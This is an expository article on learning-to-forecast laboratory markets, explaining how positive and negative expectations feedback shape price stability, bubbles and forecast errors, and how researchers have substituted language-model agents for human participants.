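# Language model agents in markets where forecasts move prices, and the risk of self-generated instability

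## How forecasts move prices in a laboratory market

A learning-to-forecast experiment is a laboratory market in which participants predict a price but do not trade. Six people sit at computers in separate cubicles, where they cannot talk or see one another's screens. Each enters a forecast of the next price. A program averages the six forecasts, puts the average into a formula that the participants have never seen, and announces the result as the market price. Then everyone forecasts again.

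For more than two decades, economists have used laboratory markets to study how people forecast prices that their forecasts help determine. Since 2024, researchers have also run these experiments with large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of people. Their experiments bear on the practical worry that AI agents whose forecasts move prices might produce bubbles and crashes with no outside cause.

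Expectations feedback is the effect of people's forecasts on the outcome they are forecasting. In a market, it is positive when higher forecasts raise the price and negative when they lower it. Share prices can show positive feedback, because buyers who expect a share to cost more next month want more of it today, and their demand raises today's price. Crop prices can show negative feedback, because farmers who expect a high price at harvest plant more, and the large harvest lowers the price. Economists traditionally study negative feedback with the "cobweb model" of farm prices. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, built one laboratory market of each kind and found that whether feedback was positive or negative largely determined how prices behaved.

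### What participants know and how they earn

*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, describes the full procedure. The experiment took place in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam in February 2003, with 78 participants, mostly students of economics and related subjects. The organisers divided them at random into thirteen groups of six. Six groups faced negative feedback and seven positive feedback, and every group forecast prices for 50 periods.

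Each participant first read a short story about the market. Under negative feedback, the participant advised an importer who had to order goods before knowing their selling price and ordered more when the participant predicted a higher one. Under positive feedback, the participant advised a trader who bought to resell one period later. Participants could therefore work out which way their forecasts pushed the price, but they had no equation and no numbers for supply or demand. For the first forecast, they knew only that the price would be between 0 and 100 euros. After that, they could see all past prices, their own past forecasts and their earnings so far. They never saw the other five participants' forecasts.

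Accuracy alone determined earnings. With the error measured as the price minus the participant's forecast, each period brought in

earnings = max(1300 − (1300/49) × error², 0)

credits, at 2600 credits to the euro. A perfect forecast was worth half a euro, and fifty of them 25 euros. Because the rule squares the error, small misses cost little: a forecast that was off by 1.30 still earned 1255 credits. An error of 7 or more earned nothing.

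The task is this narrow so that any strange price can be traced to the forecasts. In a market with real trading, a strange price could also come from a poor trade on a good forecast, or from a trader who has run out of cash. Here the program makes the trades that would be best if the forecasts were right, and nobody gains by talking the price up.

### Three price formulas

Earlier Amsterdam experiments had compared the two kinds of feedback less cleanly. Their asset markets asked for forecasts two periods ahead and their crop markets for forecasts one period ahead, so nobody could tell whether the sign or the horizon explained a difference in results. Heemeijer and colleagues therefore built two markets that differ only in sign. In both, participants forecast one period ahead. The positive-feedback market uses

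p = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise

and the negative-feedback market uses

p = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

The noise is a small random number drawn each period, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a euro. In the cover story, it comes from small traders or importers.

Both formulas have an economic basis. In the importers' market, buyers demand 123 − 1.05p units at price p, and the importers together supply a quantity equal to the average price they expect. Setting demand equal to supply and solving for p gives the negative-feedback formula. In the traders' market, demand rises with the expected resale price and falls with the current price, because money invested in the asset could have earned 5% interest elsewhere.

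Suppose all six participants forecast 70. With positive feedback, the price before noise is (20/21) × 73, or about 69.5, so everyone is wrong by less than half a euro and loses about 6 of the period's 1300 credits. With negative feedback, the price before noise is (20/21) × 53, or about 50.5, so everyone is wrong by almost 20 euros and earns nothing. The same shared mistake has these different effects on earnings even though the price is equally sensitive to forecasts in both markets. The feedback strength, meaning how far the price moves when the average forecast rises by one unit, is about 0.95 in the positive feedback market and −0.95 in the negative feedback market.

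The remaining formula belongs to an asset market from *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). Participants advise a pension fund that can hold a risky asset, which pays an average dividend of 3 per period, or leave its money in a safe account at 5%. The price today is

p = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

The asset is worth what the fund expects to sell it for next period, plus the dividend, discounted by one period's interest. Since 1/1.05 equals 20/21, the arithmetic is the same as in the one-period positive-feedback market, without the noise. The timing differs because today's price depends on forecasts of tomorrow's, so participants must submit those forecasts before they know today's price. The latest price they know is yesterday's, two periods before the one they are forecasting.

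The information differs as well. Pension fund advisers know the dividend and the interest rate, but not the formula or the number of other forecasters. The program also rejects any forecast above 1000, a limit that participants discover only by trying to exceed it.

### The fundamental price and rational expectations

All three markets have a fundamental price of 60, which is the price that the asset's payments, or supply and demand, justify. For the pension funds, it is the dividend divided by the interest rate, 3/0.05 = 60. An asset that costs 60 and pays 3 has the same yield as the safe account. For the importers, it is the price at which their planned supply matches demand. If they all expect 60, they supply 60 units, and at a price of 60 buyers want 123 − 63 = 60 units. In each price formula, a forecast of 60 gives a price of 60, apart from noise, and no other constant forecast gives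 a price equal to the forecast.

A participant in the asset market can calculate this number with one division. Participants in the one-period markets have no dividend or demand curve to work from, so they can only infer it from the prices they observe.

Whether people should end up at 60 depends on a theory of how they form expectations. The benchmark comes from Muth's (1961) *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, which proposed that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". Muth's leading example was a market much like the importers', in which the good cannot be stored and producers must start making it before they know its price. If the theory predicted prices better than the producers did, an insider who knew the theory could profit by running a firm or selling forecasts. Such opportunities disappear only when the producers'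 average expectation matches the theory's prediction, which in the simplest case is the equilibrium price.

Muth's claim requires only that business owners' forecasts scatter around the right answer. The owners don't have to solve equations, predict perfectly or agree with one another.

In the laboratory market, expectations are rational when each forecast equals the average price that the true formula implies, given everyone else's forecasts. If the other five participants forecast 90, then 60 is not the rational forecast, because the price will not be 60. Researchers in this field call a participant who forecasts 60 anyway a fundamentalist, and such a participant can lose a lot of money.

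Rational expectations also permit bubbles in the asset market. If everyone expects the price to exceed the fundamental price of 60 by an amount that grows 5% each period, the formula produces exactly that path and every forecast is correct. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) uses these "rational bubbles" as a benchmark. They grow slowly, so a price that starts 10 above the fundamental price is only about 115 above it after fifty periods. When a price climbs faster than the 5% rule allows, the bubble is speculative, and the forecasters are extrapolating rather than reasoning from the formula.

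Starting a bubble in the asset market is not easy either, because the fixed dividend yields less as the price rises. At a price of 600, it yields half a percent. To hold the price there, participants must keep forecasting 627 on average, which is 27 too high every time. If they forecast 600 instead, the price falls to about 574.

### How a language model takes a seat

A language model can replace a participant because the task consists entirely of text and numbers. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) rebuilt the two one-period markets with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as participants. Saxena and colleagues rebuilt the asset market with fifteen models from five developers.

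The procedure is much the same in both. In every period, a script sends each of the six agents the instructions that the human participants read, nearly word for word, plus some lines about the answer format. It also sends the past prices and the agent's own past forecasts and earnings. Each agent must reply with a written explanation followed by a forecast. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues asked for 30 to 50 words of reasoning. The explanation comes first because a language model generates text in order, so the forecast can draw on the reasoning. The script then uses the six forecasts to compute the price and the earnings. As in the human version, the agents exchange no messages.

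The students were paid in cash, whereas the agents' earnings are only a figure in the prompt, alongside an instruction to make that figure as large as possible.

Temperature, one of two settings with no counterpart in a human laboratory, controls the randomness of a model's output. Near 0, a model gives almost the same answer to the same prompt every time, and near 1 its answers vary more. When all six agents are copies of one model, only this randomness can make their forecasts differ in the opening period, because they receive identical prompts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Saxena and colleagues mostly used 1, because some of the OpenAI models accept no other value.

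An agent's memory is the number of its own earlier replies that it receives with each new prompt. The name is a little misleading, because an agent with a memory of 1 still gets the full record of prices and its own forecasts, and loses only the reasoning it gave for the older ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared memories of 1, 3 and 5, and the choice affected whether GPT-4's markets settled. Saxena and colleagues used a memory of 2 in their main experiments.

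### Instability without news

Self-generated instability means bubbles, crashes or persistent swings that come from the participants' own forecasts rather than from outside news. For example, a share may drop because its holders expect one another to sell, even though nothing about the company has changed. A drop because the company has lost a lawsuit would be a reaction to news.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to distinguish price moves caused by news from those caused by investors' own forecasts. In the efficient markets theory, which the economist Thomas Sargent describes as one of the earliest applications of rational expectations, investors have already used whatever patterns past prices contain. Today's price, suitably adjusted, is therefore the best forecast of tomorrow's, and only new information should move it. *Booms busts and behavioural heterogeneity* offers a rival account.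 It models the American stock market with investors who switch between expecting a trend to continue and expecting a return to fundamental value, depending on which rule has recently done better. In the model, this switching produces self-reinforcing phases that amplify departures from fundamental value. With real data, supporters of either account can usually find some piece of news near a large price move.

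The laboratory removes that ambiguity because the dividend, the interest rate and the demand curve stay the same for all fifty periods. The one-period markets have random shocks of around half a euro, but the asset market has none, so only the forecasts can explain a price of 600 there. A participant's mistake or the randomness of a language model's output at high temperature can still move the price slightly. The instability is self-generated because later forecasts turn this small movement into a boom, when it could have died out.

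Populations of AI agents may not meet a condition that Muth attached to the theory of rational expectations in 1961. He wrote that differences between individual forecasts hardly matter in the aggregate as long as one firm's error "is not strongly correlated with those of the others". Errors that firms share affect the price because they don't cancel in the average, as independent errors do. Copies of a single language model have the same training and, in these experiments, the same instructions, so their errors can't safely be assumed to be independent. People already use AI to help with financial decisions. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI during the previous year to help manage their money.

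Similar agents do not necessarily make a market unstable, however. If six identical agents all forecast 60, the market would be as calm as possible. The danger arises when agents share an error in a market with positive feedback, because the price will then land close enough to their forecast to make it look good, as with the shared forecast of 70.

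## Why the sign and strength of feedback matter

A shared forecast of 70 costs a group almost nothing under positive feedback and a whole period's pay under negative feedback. To see what this does to a market over time, it helps to measure everything from the fundamental price. Let x be the price minus 60, and f the average forecast minus 60. Apart from noise, all three price formulas then reduce to

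x = b × f

where b is the feedback strength. It is 20/21, or about 0.952, in the two positive-feedback markets and −0.952 in the negative-feedback market. In the asset market, f is the forecast of the next period's price, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Forecasts that nearly come true

Suppose all six participants forecast 90, so that f is 30. Under positive feedback, x is 28.57 and the price is 88.57. Each participant misses by 1.43 and earns 1246 of the possible 1300 credits, although the price is almost 50% too high. Under negative feedback, the same forecasts produce a price of 31.43, so each participant misses by more than 58 and earns nothing.

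When everyone makes the same forecast, the error is (1 − b) × f, where f is the forecast's distance from 60. The error is one twenty-first of that distance under positive feedback and almost twice that distance under negative feedback. A group under negative feedback therefore earns nothing once its shared forecast is 3.6 away from 60, while a group under positive feedback can agree on any price up to about 207 and still earn something.

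Noise makes the mistake even harder to notice. A group that agrees on 70 under positive feedback misses by about 0.48 on average, while the random shocks in the one-period market have a standard deviation of 0.5. A participant therefore can't tell from one period's result whether the error came from a price that is 10 too high or from a random shock.

In *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, Hommes (2013) calls these situations "almost self-fulfilling equilibria". Only a forecast of 60 comes exactly true, but with b so close to 1, every other shared forecast nearly does, so nobody has much reason to change it. Earnings in the 2003 experiment fit this account. Heemeijer and colleagues found that participants earned close to the maximum in both kinds of market, even though prices under positive feedback were mostly not near 60. After an adjustment for personal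 characteristics, four of the seven positive-feedback groups earned more than the negative-feedback groups.

### Naive, adaptive and fundamentalist forecasts

A wrong price can last because forecasts are nearly self-fulfilling. Whether the error fades, swings back and forth or grows depends on how people revise their forecasts. Economists describe these revisions with simple rules, and each rule's effect is easiest to see when all six participants use it.

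A naive forecaster expects the last price again:

forecast = last price.

Each deviation is then b times the one before, x(t) = b × x(t−1). Under positive feedback the price returns slowly towards 60, losing about 5% of its deviation each period, and takes about 14 periods to get halfway. Under negative feedback the deviation shrinks at the same rate, but the price jumps from one side of 60 to the other every period. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, a slope just below one keeps such a market stable but slow, which leaves time to watch expectations develop.

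For naive forecasters, then, the sign of the feedback greatly affects what they earn while the market settles, but not how fast it settles. Starting 30 away from 60, they would earn well from the first period under positive feedback. Under negative feedback they would earn nothing for 44 periods, because the price keeps landing on the opposite side of 60 from their forecast. Few people would put up with that, and in a typical negative-feedback group, Heemeijer and colleagues saw participants largely give up naive forecasting by the third period.

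An adaptive forecaster goes only part of the way from the old forecast to the latest price:

forecast = old forecast + w × (last price − old forecast).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 gives the naive rule. The last price's deviation from 60 is b times the old forecast's deviation, so the new forecast's deviation is (1 − w + wb) times the old forecast's. With w = 0.5, this factor is 0.976 under positive feedback and 0.024 under negative feedback.

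Those two numbers are so far apart because the price falls on the opposite side of 60 from the forecast under negative feedback, but on the same side under positive feedback. Under negative feedback, the forecast and the price are nearly the same distance from 60, so their average is almost exactly 60. If everyone forecasts 90 and the price comes out at 31.43, the next forecast is 60.71 and the next price is 59.32. Under positive feedback, the price is close to the forecast, so averaging them barely changes the next forecast. Averaging 90 with 88.57 gives 89.29, and the group needs about 29 periods to get halfway to 60, twice as long as naive forecasters.

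A fundamentalist expects a return to the fundamental price, all at once or in part:

forecast = last price + a × (60 − last price).

*Generative Agents and Expectations* (Gusella and Vicario, 2025) uses this form of the rule in a study that asked a language model to choose between fundamentalist and trend-following forecasts of American share prices. The number a runs from 0, which gives the naive rule, to 1, which means always forecasting 60. Deviations shrink by the factor b(1 − a) each period, so they fall by a third when the group expects the price to cover 30% of the distance to 60. Expecting a partial return weakens the feedback equally well whether it is positive or negative, but participants must know the fundamental price or have a good idea of it.

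### Trend followers

A trend follower adds some multiple of the latest price change to the last price:

forecast = last price + g × (last price − price before that).

Here g is the extrapolation strength. Hommes uses 0.4 for a weak trend follower and 1.3 for a strong one. A value of 1 continues the price along a straight line. Putting the rule into x = b × f gives

x(t) = b(1 + g) × x(t−1) − bg × x(t−2).

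To find out where this leads, suppose that the deviation is multiplied by the same factor λ every period. That works only if

λ² − b(1 + g)λ + bg = 0.

This equation has two roots, and the price returns to 60 only if both have an absolute value below 1. Under positive feedback, with b = 0.952, the market is stable until the product of the roots, bg, reaches 1, so g must stay below 1/b, which is 1.05. Under negative feedback, with b = −0.952, the market becomes unstable at a much lower g, when one root reaches −1. Setting λ = −1 in the equation gives g = −(1 + b)/(2b), which is 0.025. If a group extrapolates even 3% of the latest price change, prices therefore swing ever more widely.

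If everyone follows trends and nobody ever changes strategy, the negative-feedback market is far less stable than the positive-feedback one. Suppose the price in the negative-feedback market has just risen from 50 to 70, and weak trend followers with g = 0.4 forecast 78. The price instead drops to 42.9. They then forecast a further drop, which makes the next swing larger. In the long run, each deviation from equilibrium is about 1.6 times as large as the last.

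Under positive feedback, the same weak trend followers do not destabilize the price. They bring it back to 60 faster than naive forecasters do, because once the price starts falling towards 60, their forecasts extend the fall. With g = 1, the price overshoots and swings around 60 in waves about 29 periods long, which slowly die down. With g = 1.3, the waves are about 35 periods long and grow by 11% a period.

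The main difference between positive and negative feedback is whether participants are rewarded for following a trend. Suppose the price has gone from 80 to 85 and everyone extends the line to 90. Under positive feedback the price becomes 88.57, so the trend continues and the forecast earns 1246 credits. Under negative feedback the price becomes 31.43 and the forecast earns nothing. Participants will soon drop a rule that earns nothing, so trend following rarely lasts in a negative-feedback market, even though it would destabilize the market if it did. Under positive feedback, participants don't have that reason to drop it.

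Forecasters who share a mistake lose a lot under negative feedback but almost nothing under positive feedback. Whether negative-feedback markets stay calm therefore depends on people noticing their losses and changing their forecasting rule. Neither sign of feedback guarantees an outcome, and forecasters who could not change their rule would gain nothing from noticing their losses.

Better learners might avoid this problem. In one class of economic models, agents behave like statisticians, re-estimating a price equation as data come in. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Markets*, note that such agents reach 60 under both signs, though at different speeds. Convergence is therefore possible in principle even with positive feedback of 0.95. But the model fails as a description of people, since the positive-feedback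 groups in Amsterdam had not settled at 60 by the end of the experiment.

### Forecasting two periods ahead

The same straight line has a much stronger effect in the asset market. Participants there forecast two periods past the latest price they know, so extending the line adds twice the last price change to that price, and g = 2. The roots of the equation are then about 1.80 and 1.06. Both exceed 1, so the deviation grows, eventually by about 80% a period.

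Suppose the price moves by accident from 60 to 61. Everyone extends the trend and forecasts 63, so the formula gives a price of (63 + 3)/1.05, or 62.86. The next prices are 66.3, 72.4 and 83.6. The price reaches about 535 nine periods after the accident and about 915 after ten, just short of the limit on forecasts. A rational bubble that also started 1 above the fundamental price would by then be 1.6 above it.

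During such a climb, forecasts stop being nearly self-fulfilling. When the price is 205, the straight-line forecast for the following period is 213, but the actual price is 323. The forecasters earn nothing because they were too cautious, and someone looking only at their errors would advise them to extrapolate more. Paying for accuracy therefore helps sustain a steadily wrong price much more than an exploding one, and a bubble of this kind has to last through several periods in which no forecaster earns much.

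Saxena and colleagues report, from the original human experiment, that the fundamental price in this market is locally stable under several simple forecasting rules, which means that small deviations die out. The algebra gives the same result for naive and adaptive forecasters, and for trend followers whose g is below 1.05. The two-period horizon is dangerous because continuing a line on a chart, an ordinary habit, then requires a g nearly twice that limit.

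### Feedback stronger than one

In all the laboratory markets, b lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, positive and negative feedback differ again, this time in how much caution can help.

At b = 1, every shared forecast comes true, and no price is better supported than another. When b is above 1, the price overshoots the forecast. With b = 1.1, a group that forecasts 90 gets a price of 93 and learns that its forecast was too low. Naive forecasters push the price another 10% further from 60 each period. Adaptive forecasters do the same more slowly, because their factor, 1 − w + wb, is above 1 for every positive weight w. The price stops moving away only if forecasters expect it to return toward 60, covering at least 9% of the remaining distance each period.

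In an ordinary asset formula, the feedback strength b is 1/(1 + interest rate). This is below 1 when the interest rate is positive, so the formula alone cannot make deviations from fundamental value grow, but optimistic forecasts can. Hommes reports estimates for the American S&P 500 share index, using quarterly data from 1950 to 2012, from a model in which investors switch between two rules. Fundamentalists expect a deviation to shrink to 95.3% of its last known size, and trend followers expect it to grow to 103.5%. Multiplying the average expectation by b gives the factor by which deviations change. This factor stayed between 0.96 and 1 until the 1990s, then rose above 1 for several quarters during the dot-com bubble, when trend followers dominated and the market was, in Hommes's words, "temporarily explosive".

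These figures depend on a fundamental value calculated by assuming that dividends grow at a constant average rate. If investors in 1999 had good reasons to expect faster growth, the model would still classify them as trend followers. Hommes thinks that good news about the internet started the boom and trend following then amplified it. The estimate is more useful as an illustration of how a market with b below 1 can become unstable for a while than as a measurement of how much of that boom was groundless.

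Negative feedback could plausibly be stronger than −1. In the importers' market, b is minus the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand, and the experimenters chose slopes of 1 and 1.05 to keep b just above −1. If producers respond more sharply to prices than buyers do, b falls below −1 and naive forecasting fails. With b = −1.5, a shared forecast of 90 leads to a price of 15, and naive forecasts of 15 then lead to a price of 127.5.

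Caution does help here, because the problem is overreaction. Adaptive forecasters with w = 0.5 would follow a forecast of 90 with 52.5 and then 61.9, and would soon be at 60. With that weight, forecasts settle under any negative feedback weaker than −3. Under stronger negative feedback, a smaller weight still works, as long as w is below 2/(1 − b). No weight, however small, works for positive feedback above 1. Forecasters would then have to react in the opposite direction, and for that they need some idea of where the fundamental price is.

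### Markets with both kinds of feedback

Real markets usually mix the two signs. House buyers who expect higher prices push prices up, while builders who expect higher prices build more and push them down. Bao and Hommes (2015), in *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, set up such a market in the Amsterdam laboratory with 134 participants, some advising speculators and some advising construction firms. In deviations from 60, and leaving out small random shocks, the price followed

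x = (speculators' average forecast − c × constructors' average forecast) / 1.05

where c measures how strongly building responds to expected prices. If both groups forecast alike, the overall feedback strength is (1 − c)/1.05. The experimenters compared c = 0, 0.1 and 0.25, adjusting the rent so that the fundamental price was always 60. They counted a market as settled if the price came within 3 of 60 and stayed there.

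| Overall feedback strength | Price if all keep forecasting 90 | Pay for that forecast, out of 1300 | g at which trend followers destabilise the market | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 88.57 | 1246 | 1.05 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.86 | 85.71 | 813 | 1.17 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.71 | 81.43 | 0 | 1.40 | 6 of 6 |

In the markets without builders, prices differed from the fundamental price of 60 by 87% on average, and one bubble reached about 800. The average difference was 21% with a weak building response and 5% with a strong one. The markets that settled took between 27 and 42 periods to do so. Speculators and builders made nearly the same forecasts, and the two kinds of feedback cancel neatly only when they do.

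The algebra gives two reasons why the result changes somewhere between feedback strengths of 0.86 and 0.71. First, agreeing on 90 no longer earns the group anything at 0.71, so the group has a reason to move. Second, strong trend followers with g = 1.3 would destabilise the market at 0.86 but not at 0.71. However, a group that extended a straight line over two periods would still make prices explode at 0.71.

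Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2010), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, had already found that prices mostly settled when the feedback strength was 0.67 but stayed away from the fundamental price when it was 0.95. They wanted to explain why players quickly find the equilibrium in guessing games, where the winner is typically whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess, while forecasters in positive-feedback markets do not. They attributed the difference to feedback strength, since the two tasks are otherwise much alike. Bao and Hommes go further and suggest that positive-feedback markets settle only if the strength is about 0.7 or less. No market was tested between 0.71 and 0.86, so the limit could as well be 0.8.

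Real housing markets fit the laboratory results less well. Bao and Hommes note that Las Vegas, where builders can add houses easily, still had a large boom and bust in the 2000s, and that overbuilding may deepen the bust. Their experiment could not show this effect of overbuilding, because houses built in one period did not come back on sale later.

Negative feedback can also vary with the price. In an asset market that Hommes describes, computer traders always forecast 60, and the program gives them more weight the further the price is from 60. They have almost no weight near 60, but at a price of 200 they have half the weight, which cuts the feedback strength from 0.95 to about 0.47. This should prevent prices in the high hundreds but have little effect on small swings. The price in one group with these traders did keep swinging around 60 for the whole experiment, while the price in a group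 without them rose above 900.

### Complements and substitutes

More generally, economists call choices strategic complements if one person's best choice rises when others choose more, and strategic substitutes if it falls. Forecasts are complements under positive feedback and substitutes under negative feedback. As Heemeijer and colleagues note, forecasters benefit from agreeing with the majority in the first case and from disagreeing with it in the second.

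In 1985 the economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman asked what happens when only some people are rational. Suppose three participants in a group of six always forecast 90, and the other three know this and know the price formula. Under positive feedback, the informed three would bring the price down to 74.3 if they forecast 60, but their forecasts would be badly wrong. To be accurate they must forecast 87.3, which makes the price 87.3. Under negative feedback, forecasting 60 would leave the price at 45.7, while the accurate forecast of 50.3 brings it closer to 60. Well-informed people thus amplify the mistakes of others when forecasts are complements and partly offset them when forecasts are substitutes.

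A few good forecasters may not steady a positive-feedback market. If they are paid for accuracy, they do best by predicting the mistaken price that other forecasts are producing, and the better they understand the market, the more closely their forecasts will match that price. They could correct the price only by accepting losses, or if their earnings depended on something other than short-term accuracy.

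A similar difference appears when people earn money from the prices they set rather than from accurate forecasts. Heemeijer and colleagues cite experiments by Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran in which participants set prices and had to adjust them after an announced change in the money supply. Prices reached their new equilibrium much faster when participants' choices were substitutes than when they were complements.

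## What groups of people did in these markets

A positive-feedback market can settle, swing or explode, depending on how strongly its participants extrapolate. How strongly people extrapolate cannot be derived algebraically, but the Amsterdam experiments and their successors measured it.

### Settling and swinging in the one-period markets

In the 2003 experiment, prices in all six negative-feedback groups fluctuated for roughly five periods and then converged on the fundamental price of 60. Anufriev and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of the price was between 0.57 and 2.97 from then on, compared with 0.5 for the random shocks alone. Heemeijer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average price in any of these groups after the early learning phase and the rational expectations prediction. In four of the six groups, the price still varied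 more than the shocks would explain, and a mistake by one member occasionally disturbed it for a while.

None of the seven positive-feedback groups settled at 60. In four of them, the price swung slowly up and down for all fifty periods. In the other three, the price was stable over the last thirty periods, with a standard deviation below 1, but it never touched 60 in that time. These groups had settled on a wrong price, as one would expect if nearly self-fulfilling forecasts give people no reason to change their predictions.

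The opening price, which was little more than the average of six guesses, may have decided which of these things happened. Anufriev and colleagues point out that the three calm groups all started within 20 of the fundamental price, while both groups that started further away swung strongly. Seven groups are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits trend following, because a price that starts far from 60 creates a trend as it moves towards 60.

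Participants agreed with one another sooner under positive feedback than under negative feedback. Heemeijer and colleagues measured agreement by the standard deviation of the six forecasts in each period. Forecasts were more scattered under negative feedback from period 2 to period 7, and after that they were close together in both kinds of market. Yet from period 3 onwards, prices were significantly closer to 60 under negative feedback in 44 of the 48 periods. Participants earned more by disagreeing with the majority under negative feedback, and the early scatter helped the price to reach 60. Disagreeing reduced their earnings under positive feedback, so all six soon made nearly the same forecast, even though they could not see each other's.

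Heemeijer and colleagues also estimated a forecasting rule for each person. A linear rule using the last three prices and the person's own last three forecasts described 71 of the 78 participants. For 40 of them, a shorter rule was enough. It combines the last price, the person's last forecast, the number 60 and the latest price change multiplied by g, the extrapolation strength. Under positive feedback, g was significantly different from zero for 15 of 21 people, with values from 0.28 to 0.97. Under negative feedback, it was significant for only 3 of 19, and two of those three had negative values, meaning they expected price changes to reverse.

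All the positive estimates are below 1.05, the limit above which a group made up entirely of trend followers would destabilise this market. This is consistent with the slow waves and lack of explosions that occurred. The short rules also gave almost no weight to 60 under positive feedback, whereas people under negative feedback typically forecast something between the last price and 60, although nobody had told them that number.

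Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena (*The term structure of cross-sectional dispersion of expectations*, 2018) later ran markets of both kinds and asked participants for long-run forecasts as well as the usual short-run ones. Asking for long-run forecasts changed neither the prices nor the short-run forecasts. Rational expectations again described only the negative-feedback markets well.

### The asset markets

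The one-period experiment kept forecasts between 0 and 100 at the start, and its prices never had much room to move. Two asset-market experiments, published in 2005 and 2008, show what happens when prices have more room. *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) brings together all twenty markets from the two experiments. In ten of them, the price formula also gave a small weight, never more than a quarter, to computer traders who always forecast the fundamental price.

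| Fundamental price | Forecasts allowed | Computer traders | Markets | What the price did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 to 100 | no | 4 | settled in one, swung widely in three |
| 60 | 0 to 100 | yes | 7 | settled slowly in two, kept swinging in two, swung less and less in two, followed an irregular path in one |
| 40 | 0 to 100 | yes | 3 | swung widely |
| 60 | 0 to 1000 | no | 6 | rose into a bubble in five, moved erratically in one |

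The seven markets in the second row had the same instructions, formulas and random shocks, but their outcomes differed. This is hard to explain if everyone used the same fixed forecasting rule.

The comparison between the first and last rows matters most for bubbles. With forecasts limited to 100, the price formula cannot produce a price above 98, so a group that extrapolated rising prices could not push them up for long. The 2008 experiment raised the limit to 1000, and prices rose to many times the fundamental value. It also removed the random shocks, but that should make a market calmer if it has any effect, so the wider forecast range is much more likely to have caused the higher prices.

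At least one person in the 2005 markets seems to have worked out the fundamental price, 60, from the dividend and the interest rate. Anufriev and Hommes describe a participant who forecast 60 for the first four periods, while the rest of the group forecast less and the price came out well below 60. The participant then began to follow the trend instead. Knowing the fundamental price didn't help, because the participant's pay depended on the other five people in the group, who weren't using it.

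### Rational and speculative bubbles

A high price is not by itself evidence of irrational forecasting, because it may belong to a rational bubble, which follows the path

price = 60 + c × 1.05^t

where t counts periods and c is how far above 60 the path starts. The natural logarithm of the deviation from 60 therefore rises by ln(1.05), or 0.049, each period. In a speculative bubble it rises faster.

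Most of the bubbles in the 2008 experiment were speculative. The original analysis found bubbles growing significantly faster than 5%, the rate of a rational bubble, in four of the six groups. A fifth group also had a bubble, but its growth was compatible with a rational one. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes, 2012) reexamines the bubbles and dates the three clearest to periods 7 to 26 in one group and 7 to 29 in two others.

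Hüsler and colleagues then asked whether the growth rate was itself increasing. For the three clearest bubbles they fitted

growth in the log deviation = a + k × last deviation

to many different stretches of the price record. A rational bubble has k = 0 and a = 0.049. If k is above zero, the price grows faster the higher it already is. In all three groups, k was indistinguishable from zero in the early part of the bubble and significantly positive later. An alternative equation, in which growth depends on the previous period's growth, fitted less well. Hüsler and colleagues conclude that participants anchored their forecasts on the level of the price more than on its recent return.

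The evidence for acceleration is convincing, partly because it appears even though the pricing formula holds high prices down. If all six people forecast 1000, the formula gives a price of only 955, which flattens the top of every bubble. The evidence for anchoring is weaker. It comes from three price series of about twenty points each and doesn't use the individual forecasts. One of the three series also includes a forecast that was apparently wrong by a factor of ten because of a misplaced decimal point.

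Saxena and colleagues use a simpler definition based only on the price level. They count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental price, for at least three periods in a row. This is easier to apply to hundreds of simulated markets, but it doesn't distinguish rational bubbles from speculative ones. In practice, this rarely causes confusion within fifty periods, because a rational bubble meets the definition in that time only if it starts more than 20 above the fundamental price.

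### Testing forecasts for bias

Researchers can also test rational expectations on the forecasts themselves. The forecast error is the price minus the forecast. If expectations are rational, errors average zero, and nothing the forecaster knew at the time helps to predict them.

Average forecast errors can reveal a bias that no participant would notice in any single period. A group that keeps forecasting 70 in the one-period positive-feedback market has an average error of −0.48. Over fifty periods, the average of the random shocks has a standard error of only 0.07, so the bias is nearly seven standard errors from zero.

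During a boom and crash, the average can be misleading. A group that forecasts 100 too low for ten periods on the way up and 100 too high for ten periods on the way down has an average error of zero. Its errors are still easy to predict, because they are positive after a price rise and negative after a fall. For this reason researchers also regress the error on something the forecaster could see. Linta (2026), in *Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback*, uses the latest known value:

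error = constant + β × latest value.

Under rational expectations, β is zero. A negative β means that people overreact, since their forecasts are too high after a high value and too low after a low one. A positive β means that they underreact.

Neither test measures how close a forecast is to the fundamental price, so someone who correctly anticipated how a group of trend followers would behave could pass both with forecasts in the hundreds.

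### Common and dispersion error

A further calculation separates the mistakes that a group shares from those that its members make individually. In every period,

average squared error = (price − average forecast)² + average of (forecast − average forecast)².

The first term on the right is the common error and the second is the dispersion error. Averaging more forecasts removes dispersion error but does not change the common error.

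If six forecasts are 86, 88, 90, 90, 92 and 94, their average is 90. The dispersion error, which is their average squared distance from that average, is 6.67. In the positive-feedback market without noise, these forecasts give a price of 88.57. The common error, which is the squared difference between the average forecast and the price, is 1.43² = 2.04. The total error is 8.71, and most of it comes from disagreement. Under negative feedback, the same forecasts give a price of 31.43. The dispersion error is still 6.67, but the common error rises to about 3,431.

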